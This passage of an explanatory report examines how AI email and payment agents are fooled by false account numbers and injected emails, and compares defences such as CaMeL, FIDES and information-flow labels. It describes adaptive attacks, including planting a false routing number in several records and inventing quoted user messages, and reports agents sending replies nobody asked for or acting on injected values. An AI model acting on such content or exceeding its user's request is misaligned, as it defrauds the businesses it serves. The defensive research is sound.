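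False destinations, such as a fraudulent recipient or routing number, are the closest category to invoice fraud. Sonnet 4.6 accepted roughly a third of these and the other models accepted 55% to 70%, though the benchmark has at most 30 such cases. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login details or deleted files. Those actions look dangerous in any context, but a payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment.

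The framework also affected the success rate. Email attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 58.3% and 62.5% of the time on the other two frameworks. But 58.3% of 40 cases is not a whole number, so the researchers must have counted these results differently, which may explain part of the gap.

Agents were more trusting when they recognised the sender. In eight data-leak cases, Sonnet 4.6 disclosed all 40 planted secrets, but only 19 when the researchers replaced colleagues' names with job titles. The sender's role also seemed to matter. A request from the treasurer, who handled the payment, succeeded, while one from the higher-ranking chief financial officer failed, though that request was also vaguer. An intruder in the sawmill's mailbox writes under a name the agent knows and in a role that includes sending bank details.

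### Commands, statements and cross-checks

Wei and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6 cross-checked when it read commands but not when it read false statements of fact. Their closest comparison is three IT operations cases in which the agent read a false alert on a web page that looked like a compliance dashboard.

| The alert | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Told the reader to update the deployment history | Checked four sources, found no support for the alert, and changed nothing |
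| Told the reader to update an incident log | Called the alert a prompt injection, but repeated the false value in its warning |
| Stated that a system's fingerprint did not match | Reported the mismatch as real in a document for a vice president |

The researchers' explanation is that an agent working on an incident is supposed to report discrepancies, and a false statement is a discrepancy it can report but contains no instruction for it to refuse.

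Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the alerts differed in more than their wording. In the first case, the company's database and another part of the same web page both contradicted the alert. The agent may not have had such clear evidence in the third case.

Another result from the same study also counts against a simple rule about wording, because it shows that a false statement can fail if the agent uses a record that contradicts it. The researchers built 12 versions of a dashboard that displayed wrong values, some with a cover story. None deceived any model, because the agents had local files with different values and preferred those.

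In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) sent agents messages that described a made-up technical problem with the mailbox, so that the attacker's action looked like the repair. This worked in 353 of 480 controlled trials (73.5%), while standard injected commands worked in 4.6% to 8.1%. The messages combined a false statement with a reason to act, so this isn't a clean comparison of statements and commands. Adding a step that checked the mailbox's real state effectively blocked the attack, which had worked because nothing made the agents check the false claim.

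### The false routing number

One of the ClawSafety attacks concerned a wire routing number, which banks use to direct transfers. Wei and colleagues describe how they developed the attack over five rounds.

The early emails failed because they asked for sensitive codes or contained suspicious-looking values. The researchers then wrote a realistic email from the team's treasurer with a false routing number. The agent compared the number with five other records, which matched each other but not the email, and identified the message as a likely business email compromise. The researchers next put the false number in a file and had the email refer to it. The agent rejected that too, because the file didn't match any of the other records.

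The attack succeeded once the researchers put the false number in five places. The agent compared the sources as before, found that they agreed, and accepted the number. The planted records also made it look as if the team had discussed the change weeks earlier, which may have helped.

The failed attempts are encouraging because the agent did, without being told to, what a careful clerk should do with the timber invoice. A similar agent would have a fair chance of catching an intruder who controls only the sawmill's mailbox. But this account describes how the researchers designed a test, so it doesn't give a rate at which agents catch such emails.

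The successful attempt went beyond the benchmark's rules, which let the attacker write to only one channel. An outsider who can only send email could not have planted the other records, but an intruder in the furniture maker's mailbox could have.

### Many records, one attacker

Five records that agree are strong evidence only if each could have been wrong independently of the others. If one intruder can edit all five, their agreement is weak evidence because the intruder could have made the same change in each.

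A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that in a share *c* of frauds, the intruder controls every record in the mailbox and makes them all match the false account number. In the remaining frauds, each record has a small chance *q* of matching the false number anyway, for example because of an earlier fraudulent payment that nobody noticed. If the agent checks *k* records, the chance that all of them match in a fraud is:

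*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᵏ

If a genuine account number always matches the records, then finding that every record agrees raises the odds that the number is genuine by a factor of 1 divided by the chance that an altered number would also match them all. The table uses invented values, *c* = 10% and *q* = 5%.

| Records that match the invoice | Chance of this in a fraud | Odds that the number is genuine multiply by |
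|---|---|---|
| 1 in the mailbox | 14.5% | 6.9 |
| 2 in the mailbox | 10.2% | 9.8 |
| 5 in the mailbox | 10.0% | 10 |
| 5 in the mailbox and 1 outside it | 0.5% | 200 |

Records in the mailbox can multiply the odds by at most 1/*c*, which is 10 here, and two records almost reach that limit. One record that the intruder can't edit adds far more than the third, fourth and fifth mailbox records combined. If an agent tells the clerk that it confirmed the account in five places, it should also say which of those places someone with the mailbox password could have changed.

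### Emails that differ in one clause

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested agents on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair share their main text and differ in one clause. In the harmful version, the clause falsely claims or implies that the recipient's AI assistant already has permission to reply. In the harmless version, it might just mention that an automated reply would be fine.

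The attack takes the form of a subtle edit, but the false detail is a permission rather than a bank account. The agent should answer both emails if its user told it to handle replies, but send nothing after either if the user wanted only a summary.

The researchers tested LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model, and SecAlign-70B, a version of it trained to resist prompt injection. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

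| User's request and email version | LLaMA-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only, harmless clause | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only, false permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies allowed, harmless clause | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies allowed, false permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

In the first two rows, every reply is a mistake. The false permission added only 4.2 percentage points for LLaMA and 3.1 for SecAlign, so it did not cause most of the mistakes. Both models often sent replies that nobody had asked for. SecAlign did worse than the model it came from, so its training against injected commands did not teach it to stay within the limits of the user's request.

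The researchers also ran two detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. They measured the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random harmful email than to a random harmless one. The results were 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector that reads only the email could hardly do well, because whether the claimed permission is false depends on the user's request, which the email doesn't contain.

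Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better on the original emails, failing in 0.67% of 150 sampled scenarios. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then had a second model rewrite each email in response to the agent's behaviour, with three separate attempts of up to 15 rounds each. This attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios. It usually made up an earlier message from the user and quoted it below the new email, and the agent treated the quotation as the user's own words. The best of these emails also worked unchanged on other models, succeeding in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

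An intruder in the user's mailbox could send a real message from the user's account, so they would not need to make up a quotation.

Two further experiments involved no deliberate deception. In the first, a user gave the agent authority over some tasks, and a contact then asked for something outside that authority. GPT-5.4 carried out 36.2% of these requests without earlier exchanges to learn from and 24.5% with them. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0%. Past messages help an agent judge what is normal, at least when nobody has tampered with those messages.

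In the second experiment, one email thread contained both a task the agent was allowed to do and an outside message it was not allowed to send. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The furniture maker could try a similar rule, with the clerk telling the agent that permission to handle the sawmill's delivery emails does not include changes to bank details.

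### Are some errors unavoidable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. They support this with a short proof:

1. Before it acts, the agent has some information, *o*, made up of facts it has verified and claims it hasn't.
2. In one possible situation the action is right. In another, an attacker has produced exactly the same information and the action is wrong.
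3. The agent's policy gives some probability, *p*, of acting on *o*. Since the information is the same, *p* is the same in both situations.
4. The agent wrongly acts in the attack with probability *p*, and wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. The two add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

This extends the earlier problem of the two identical timber invoices to an agent that decides partly at random. The proof is correct, but it applies only where two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it does not show they exist in every deployment. They argue for that informally, on the grounds that an attacker can invent endless different claims while each verification method covers only some of them.

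That argument is convincing for a general assistant, which might have to judge claims about permissions, deadlines, policies and unhappy clients. It is weaker for payments. Before paying the sawmill, the agent mainly needs to verify that the account belongs to the sawmill. Whatever the cover story, it can check the account against a supplier list that the attacker can't edit, unless the supplier is new or says it has changed banks.

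The proof also treats both errors alike, though their consequences can be very different. In the earlier example, 4 of the 204 invoices with changed accounts were frauds. If each invoice were for 48,200 euros, paying them all without a check would lose about 945 euros per invoice on average. Holding an honest invoice takes 15 minutes of someone's time and perhaps delays payment by a day. The agent should therefore hold all 204, even though 200 of them are honest.

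Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian mention that an agent could resolve the uncertainty by asking the user or checking outside records. Their conclusion applies to an agent that has to decide alone, but an agent paying invoices can usually wait for a person to answer.

### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

The gap between 0.67% and 96.7% for Sonnet 4.6 came from letting the attacker try again. Many tests of defences use a fixed set of attacks, so a defence can score well by recognising their wording. AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma and colleagues, measures how well defences work when the wording changes.

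AutoDojo uses a language model as the attacker. The model receives the success rate of each earlier attempt, generates possible reasons for the failures, and writes a new version. It does this six times for each target, without access to the defence or the agent's reasoning. This is a reasonable approximation of a fraudster, who can count the payments that arrive. An intruder with access to a victim's assistant might learn even faster by testing messages on it directly.

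The table shows how often attacks succeeded against four defences on GPT-4o-mini. The first three remove suspicious text before the agent reads it, and the fourth, DRIFT, checks the agent's actions against a plan.

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones resist attacks better. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against the PIGuard filter from zero to 8.2%. PIGuard also removed so much legitimate text that the agent completed only 54.4% of its ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%.

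One of the successful attacks resembled the timber fraud. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. In the fixed attack, the file contained a command to send money to the attacker, and PIGuard deleted most of it. AutoDojo's version looked like an ordinary bill, with the attacker's account in the payment details and a notice that the account had changed. PIGuard removed nothing and the agent paid, though only a simulated 0.01. The attacking model had started with commands and arrived at a false value by trial and error.

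Attacks worked better when the user specified less. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user gave every detail and 54.2% of cases where the user left the choice of action to the content, though the second figure comes from only 24 cases. A request to pay an invoice falls between these two kinds of request.

In *CODEL*, where they argue for a defence of their own, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) found an effect similar to AutoDojo's without automated search. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that the harmful step looked like part of a normal workflow, while keeping the attacker's goal and the function it needed. Successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 against Meta-SecAlign, from 7 to 16 against PIGuard, and from 4 to 26 against TSGuard.

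Six rounds of adaptive rewriting may miss an attack that a patient criminal would find, so even AutoDojo's figures are better read as a minimum. Defences that track where a value came from held up much better than the filters.

### What makers report about current models

AI companies test their models for prompt injection before release and publish the results in documents called system cards. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers prompt injection tests.

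An overall figure can hide differences between kinds of attack. Email agents face attacks that come through tools and outside content. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 failed more often against these than against attacks made directly through the chat, where it rarely failed.

The relevant measure for the timber invoice is how often a model acts on a false value when the message contains no command. A model that resists commands may still act on false values. In tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 resisted nearly all of AgentDojo's standard commands, but about half of their data attacks succeeded. A company choosing an agent should therefore ask the maker whether its tests included false values, whether the attacker could adapt, and whether the agent had a reliable record to check.

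OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to prompt injection tests, even when the failure rate is very low.

### Noticing a change and acting on it

An agent can notice a changed detail and still act on it, so attack success rates don't directly measure noticing. In one ClawSafety case, a script secretly changed values in a settings file. GPT-5.1 used the new values without noticing the change. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed it, but attributed it to a data-entry error and used the new values anyway. Sonnet 4.6 traced the change to the script and refused to use the new values.

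An agent could easily make Gemini's mistake with the timber invoice. It might notice that 7741 is not the usual account, assume the sawmill has switched banks, and pay.

An agent can also avoid an attack without telling anyone. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave LLaMA and SecAlign 4,300 emails containing human-written injections and asked for a summary with a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an unauthorised email, but LLaMA flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. If the furniture maker's agent silently ignored a false account number, the clerk would not learn that someone had broken into the sawmill's mailbox.

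These results are hard to compare with those of the loan reviewers in the study by Ren and colleagues, who raised a concern that traced back to a real edit in only 10.6% of their judgements. Sonnet 4.6 avoided 55% of the email attacks in ClawSafety, but the agents had a workspace full of records to compare, while the reviewers were looking at forged PDFs, many of which contained no internal contradiction. Wei and colleagues did not give their cases to people. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told the model that wrote their emails to make the false clause convincing enough to fool a careful human reader, but this instruction does not show whether the emails would fool one.

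A fair comparison would give clerks and agents the same invoices, some with a changed account number, and the same access to older invoices and the supplier list. It would count the altered invoices each group paid and the genuine ones each group held up. Without the second count, an agent that questioned every invoice would get a perfect score.

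## Defences that track where each value came from

An agent can record where an account number came from even if it cannot tell whether the number is right. Some defences keep that record in ordinary software outside the model, so a more persuasive email does not weaken them. They usually also prevent the model that plans the work from reading anything an outsider could have written.

### One model plans and another reads

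In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and decides which functions to call, but never reads emails, files or web pages. A quarantined model reads those but cannot call functions, and only returns values, such as an amount or a date.

CaMeL, one of the defences that Choi and colleagues tested, builds on this design. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and calls the tools. For the timber invoice, a simplified plan might be:

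```
email   = find_email(sender="sawmill", subject="invoice")
details = ask_reader(email, "What are the amount and account number?")
send_money(recipient=details.account, amount=details.amount)
```

The privileged model writes all three lines before the agent opens the email. `ask_reader` sends the email to the quarantined model, and the interpreter stores the answer without showing it to the privileged model. Suppose the PDF contains a hidden instruction to forward the company's contracts to a stranger. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it cannot call functions, and the program has no line that forwards anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses such designs formally, concludes that an injection cannot add a call to the plan.

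The drawback is that the plan has to anticipate everything. If the clerk says "deal with the sawmill's email", the steps are in the email, which the privileged model cannot read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that the two-model design has no solution for such tasks.

A planner may write a plan in which untrusted data determines which tools run. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) told CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model, which does CaMeL's planning, wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose any of them. With CaMeL's other checks turned off, this attack succeeded in two trials.

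The design also does not protect against a false account number. In the plan above, the interpreter stores the number ending in 7741 in `details.account` and pays that account, as the plan specifies.

### Labels and how they spread

In information-flow control, software labels each piece of data by its source and checks the labels before a sensitive action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system of this kind.

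The simplest labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is U if either value is untrusted:

T ⊔ T = T  T ⊔ U = U  U ⊔ U = U

Copying or reformatting an untrusted value does not make it trusted. In FIDES, a model's answer gets the join of the labels on everything the model read, since any of it may have influenced the answer.

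Other labels record who may read a value. If Anna and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. These labels help prevent leaks, but the labels that matter for payment fraud are those that record where a value came from.

Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. One strict policy that Costa and colleagues describe allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to call the function and all the inputs are trusted. If ℓ_f is the label on the decision and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on the inputs, the condition is:

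ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

An ordinary agent with one model would soon get stuck under this policy, because everything it writes after reading an email is untrusted. FIDES therefore shows its planning model a placeholder, such as `email_1.body`, in place of untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that keeping untrusted text from the planner, as CaMeL also does, allows more flexible rules. For example, a company could require a trusted recipient for every message but allow untrusted text in the message itself.

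The tracking has to cover every way that one value can affect another, and some are easy to miss. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a plan inserts it into a longer piece of text. They also found a subtler gap, which arises when an untrusted value determines whether an assignment runs. Suppose a plan sets `changed` to "no", then sets it to "yes" if the sawmill's email announces a new account. If the email doesn't announce one, `changed` stays "no". That answer also depends on the email, but CaMeL marks `changed` as untrusted only if the second assignment runs, so it still treats "no" as trusted.

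### The invoice under a strict policy

The interpreter now reaches the payment of 48,200 euros with these labels:

| Value | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to call `send_money` | The clerk's request | T |
| The amount, 48,200 euros | The PDF | U |
| The account ending in 7741 | The PDF | U |

The strict policy blocks the fraudulent payment, but it would also block payment of the genuine invoice, which gets the same labels. The clerk asked the agent to pay using the details in the invoice, and the policy forbids this.

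More detailed labels don't remove the problem. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have written a value, so the company could accept account numbers that only the sawmill could have written. An intruder in the sawmill's mailbox writes as the sawmill, so the false number would get the same label as the real one.

Garby and colleagues make the dilemma precise with a theorem about LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents, in which every value has a label. They proved, with a computer checking each step, that changing a program's untrusted inputs cannot change its trusted outputs, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program that doesn't deliberately override a label.

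Suppose the agent can pay only a trusted account number. Let *p* be the chance that it pays 3086 when the invoice says 3086, and let *q* be the chance that it pays 7741 when the invoice says 7741. Because language models are partly random, the theorem is about probabilities. It implies that one set of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, is at least as large as the agent's real probability of every trusted outcome under both invoices. That set has to give at least *p* to paying 3086 and at least *q* to paying 7741, so:

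*p* + *q* ≤ 1

| How the agent behaves | *p* | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Pays whatever account the invoice lists | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses every account number from an invoice | 0 | 0 |
| Pays the sawmill's account from a trusted record | 1 | 0 |

No agent with this protection can behave as the first row describes, because that would break the limit. The furniture maker wants the result in the third row, which is possible only if the agent gets the account number from somewhere other than the invoice.

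### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and compared it with CaMeL on the simulated bank in AgentDojo. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 attacks, which make 144 pairs. They ran each task and each pair three times per model, but some CaMeL runs did not finish.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacked runs resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
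| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 432 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies stopped every attack but roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. Randori, which always enforces its policies, resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies.

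With only 16 tasks, these percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval around Randori's 75% extends about 19 points either way, so the results don't show that it is better than CaMeL without policies. The drop to 37.5% is more convincing because it happened with both models and has a known cause. The policies forbid steps the tasks require.

The totals also make the attacks look harder to stop than they were. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool call that no sensible plan for the user's task would include, such as a payment when the user only wanted a summary of recent transactions. The two-model design usually stops those attacks without any labels. Only the other 47 pairs, which account for 423 of Randori's 1,296 runs, tested much beyond the two-model design.

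FIDES failed many tasks for a different reason. In tests with GPT-4o, now an old model, Costa and colleagues found that an undefended agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks. FIDES completed 65.0% with its policies off and 52.5% with them on. Most of the drop therefore occurred without any policy blocking an action, partly because GPT-4o confused placeholder names. A stronger reasoning model, o1, did better overall. Many of the remaining banking failures were intentional, since those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

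With policies on, no real injection succeeded against FIDES. But the attacks in that test were commands, and the policies checked only whether untrusted text had influenced the decision to make a call, not the call's inputs. The timber payment would probably pass such a policy, because the decision to pay comes from the clerk and the false number reaches `send_money` inside a placeholder.

Randori's policies have a similar gap. Its `send_money` function requires a trusted recipient, but the function that schedules a future payment requires only a trusted amount. If the clerk typed "48,200 euros" and asked the agent to schedule the payment, the account number could come from the altered invoice. Garby and colleagues say they deliberately simplified the policies for a proof of concept. Their theorem guarantees that the labels are correct, but someone still has to write a policy that checks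 the necessary ones.

### Endorsement and the replaced file

Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies partly because it can use endorsement, an explicit decision to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted for a given use. The planning model writes the endorsement into the plan before the agent reads any outside data. In the timber example, the plan might contain this line:

```
account = endorse(ask_reader(email, "What is the account number?"))
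```

The account number is now trusted, and `send_money` accepts it.

Endorsement is fairly safe when there are only a few possible values. Garby and colleagues describe an agent that sorts an email into one of a fixed set of categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. With *n* categories, the sender can influence the reply by at most log₂ *n* bits. For eight categories that is 3 bits, and the worst result is a wrong subject line. A ten-digit account number, by contrast, contains about 33 bits, enough to identify any account at the bank.

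In LLMbda, endorsing a value leaves it untrusted if untrusted data determined whether the program reached the endorsement. An attacker can't get a value endorsed just by tricking the agent into running code that endorses it. But this safeguard doesn't apply when the planner itself decides to endorse whatever account number the invoice contains. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that no technical property justifies trusting such a number. The justification is that the user asked the agent to pay the bill in that file.

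Both of Randori's failures came from a task of this kind. The user asked the agent to read a text file and follow the payment instructions in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. The agent endorsed the details and paid.

Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2 on the same pair of task and attack, the one most like the timber fraud. Garby and colleagues ran that pair three times on each of three models. GPT-5.2 failed twice, and the other two models did not fail. Three runs per model are far too few to estimate a failure rate for the pair, but Randori's overall failure rate of about 0.15% is no reason to expect it to catch an altered invoice.

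Removing endorsement blocks the attack, because the account number from the file stays untrusted and `send_money` refuses it. It also blocks the honest version of the task. Garby and colleagues tested this with two models:

| Model | Tasks completed with endorsement | Without endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 54.2% |

Three of the 16 tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, which is impossible without endorsement. Even without endorsement, Randori completed a larger share of tasks than CaMeL did with its policies on (37.5%), possibly because Randori's policies are less strict. The researchers report no such comparison for GPT-5.2, the only model that failed, but the policy would block the payment whichever model wrote the plan.

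### Do four systems share this limit?

Garby and colleagues argue that no defence based on information flow can solve this problem. They say that four independent systems (their own, CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT) left the same few cases unsolved. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) introduces TACIT, in which the agent writes programs in Scala and the compiler rejects any that could leak data marked as secret.

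The published results support a narrower claim, because the unsolved cases fall into two kinds. Only Randori and CaMeL made the payment from a replaced file. CaMeL did so in one of 144 banking trials with the model o4-mini-high, and its developers consider the case outside their threat model.

TACIT's only failure was in the travel environment. The user asked to book a hotel whose reviews contained an attacker's recommendation for another hotel. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack. CaMeL had a similar failure, and the FIDES researchers discounted one like it. These cases are better evidence about AgentDojo's scoring than about payments.

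TACIT let through no banking attacks in 144 trials with each of two models, but this doesn't show that it solved the payment problem. Its main guarantee covers leaked secrets rather than false values. It also completed fewer than 60% of the banking tasks, so it may have failed some that involved making a payment using details in a file.

The inequality *p* + *q* ≤ 1 supports the researchers' conclusion better than the count of systems does. If an agent's payments depend on a file's contents, they also depend on what an attacker writes in that file.

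*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter defence, which hides the untrusted parts of a web page from the agent. To learn something from a hidden part, the agent asks a quarantined model a question and specifies the type of answer, which can be yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date or a choice from a fixed list. A command such as "send the contracts to this address" fits none of these types, so it can't reach the agent.

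The researchers tested three agents on 100 tasks across ten invented websites, including a bank and an email service. The agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. In a separate test, none of the injected commands succeeded.

A false account number made up only of digits can still get through, because it is a valid whole number. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make the quarantined model return a false value of the right type. They say this usually makes the agent less useful rather than causing a security violation, unless the agent then acts on the value. In payment fraud, the agent does act on it, so one false account number is enough for the attack to succeed.

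An IBAN contains letters, so it would need a text answer, which their system allows only if the user approves it. The clerk would then see an account number from the sawmill's invoice and have to decide whether it was right. The company could instead make the agent choose from a fixed list of accounts that excludes 7741. But then the protection would come from the list.

### Values that pass between agents

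Some companies divide the work between several agents, and the label recording where a value came from can get lost when one agent passes the value to another. Suppose the furniture maker has a mail agent, a payment agent and a coordinating agent. The mail agent returns the details from the invoice, and the coordinator writes to the payment agent: "Pay 48,200 euros to the account ending in 7741." The payment agent treats the coordinator as its user, so it trusts the account number even though it came from the invoice.

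Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this boundary laundering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinator copied the instruction into its message to the notification agent, which then also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

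Their solution gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The coordinator can write "pay the supplier with the details provided", but it must send the account number separately, with its label attached. The payment agent's planning model never reads the number. The researchers tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. The first column of percentages shows averages across five models. The other columns show how far task completion fell with CaMeL, in percentage points, on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks.

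| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks lost, all five models | Tasks lost, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% | | |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 points | 13.4 points |
| CaMeL with separate channels | 0.0% | 24.8 points | about 14.3 points |

More capable models generally lost fewer tasks with these defences, so the losses may shrink as models improve. The security results are harder to interpret because one of the strongest models, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL, which suggests that the attacks were weak by current standards.

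The researchers also ran these tests without any policies on the values. The separate channels stop an invoice from giving the payment agent new instructions, but the false account number would still pass through the data channel, and `send_money` would use it. Because the number arrives with its label, the company can add a policy that checks the label. Again, that policy could only block both invoices or allow both to be paid.

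### What tracking secures

Tracking gives the clearest protection when the user supplies the important value. If the clerk tells the agent to pay the account ending in 3086, and the policy requires a trusted recipient, nothing in the invoice can change where the money goes. Rewording the email doesn't help an attacker, because the software enforces the rule without judging the text.

The clerk doesn't have to type account numbers if the company has a supplier list that the attacker cannot edit. The plan can look up the account under the name the clerk gave:

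```
account = supplier_list["sawmill"].account
send_money(recipient=account, amount=details.amount)
```

The amount still comes from the invoice, so the policy has to allow an untrusted amount, perhaps up to a limit. An attacker could then change how much the sawmill receives but could not redirect the payment.

A request to pay all the invoices due this week is harder, because the agent has to read each invoice to find out which supplier sent it. If the quarantined model must choose one supplier from a list of 40, an attacker can influence the choice of recipient by at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. The worst result is a payment to the wrong supplier, which the company is much more likely to recover than a payment to a fraudster.

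These guarantees hold only if the labels are correct. A supplier list that the agent can update from an email should not count as trusted. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages are trustworthy. If an intruder who has logged in as the clerk asks for a payment to 7741, the account number gets the label T and the policy allows the payment.

When a supplier really changes banks, the new account number may exist only in an email. The software can hold the payment and tell the clerk that the number came from a PDF and doesn't match the supplier list. That gives the clerk more information than a request to approve a payment to "the sawmill". Someone still has to decide whether to endorse the new number, because the label recording its source is the same whether the sawmill or a fraudster wrote it.

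## Checks outside the agent: call-backs, payee matching and signed authorisations

Someone at the furniture maker has to decide whether the account ending in 7741 belongs to the sawmill. An intruder may control everything in the mailbox, so the checks below rely on information from elsewhere. Most of them would stop an outsider or someone who forges email threads, so the table covers only the two stronger attackers.

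| Check | Trusted reference | Against an intruder in the supplier's mailbox | Against an intruder in the customer's mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on changed accounts | The company's supplier list | Works | Works unless the mailbox login also opens the list |
| Call-back | A person at the supplier, on a number already on record | Works | Works if the number is stored outside the mailbox |
| Payee-name matching | The bank's record of who holds the account | Usually works | Usually works if the payee's name comes from outside the mailbox |
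| Signed or network-delivered invoice | The supplier's invoicing system | Works unless the mailbox also gives access to that system | Works if the customer refuses ordinary emailed invoices |
| Signed mandate | Limits the user approved in advance | Works if the limits name the right account | The same, if the intruder can't sign as the user |

### The supplier list

Before each payment, the company's software can compare the account number on the invoice with the one on the supplier list. If they differ, as they do for the timber invoice, the software holds the payment until someone verifies the new number.

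Changes to the list need a hold too, since a fraudster may announce a new account two weeks before sending the invoice. The hold should also cover phone numbers, because a fraudster who changes the sawmill's number first will answer the call meant to verify the account.

In *Helping you protect your payments as AI changes the fraud landscape*, Khilnani, who runs fraud education at the bank Wells Fargo, recommends that one employee enter a change and another approve it from a different computer. A second agent is a poor substitute for the second employee if it reads the same mailbox, because the same false email can mislead both.

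The hold can't help with new suppliers or with a false number that is already on the list.

### Calling the supplier

When a supplier announces new bank details, Khilnani advises phoning a known contact on the number in the company's own system. An intruder in the sawmill's mailbox can change the phone number on the invoice, but can't easily answer calls to the sawmill's real number.

It matters who starts the call, because an employee who calls a number already on record doesn't have to judge whether a face or voice is real. Khilnani describes a 2024 fraud in which an employee in Hong Kong paid out more than $25 million after a video call with what seemed to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom the fraudsters had faked with AI.

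The caller should ask the sawmill to read out its account number from its own bank records rather than from a sent email, which the intruder may have written. Asking only whether the sawmill sent an invoice won't reveal a changed account number, because the sawmill did send one. Judith Hawarden spoke to the law firm on the day she paid but did not check the account number.

In the earlier example, 204 of a company's 20,000 invoices a year showed a changed account, and four of those changes were fraudulent. The table shows the work involved in calling about all 204 and what it would cost, using an invented staff rate of 40 euros an hour.

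| Time per changed account | Hours a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 17 | 680 euros |
| 15 minutes | 51 | 2,040 euros |
| 30 minutes | 102 | 4,080 euros |

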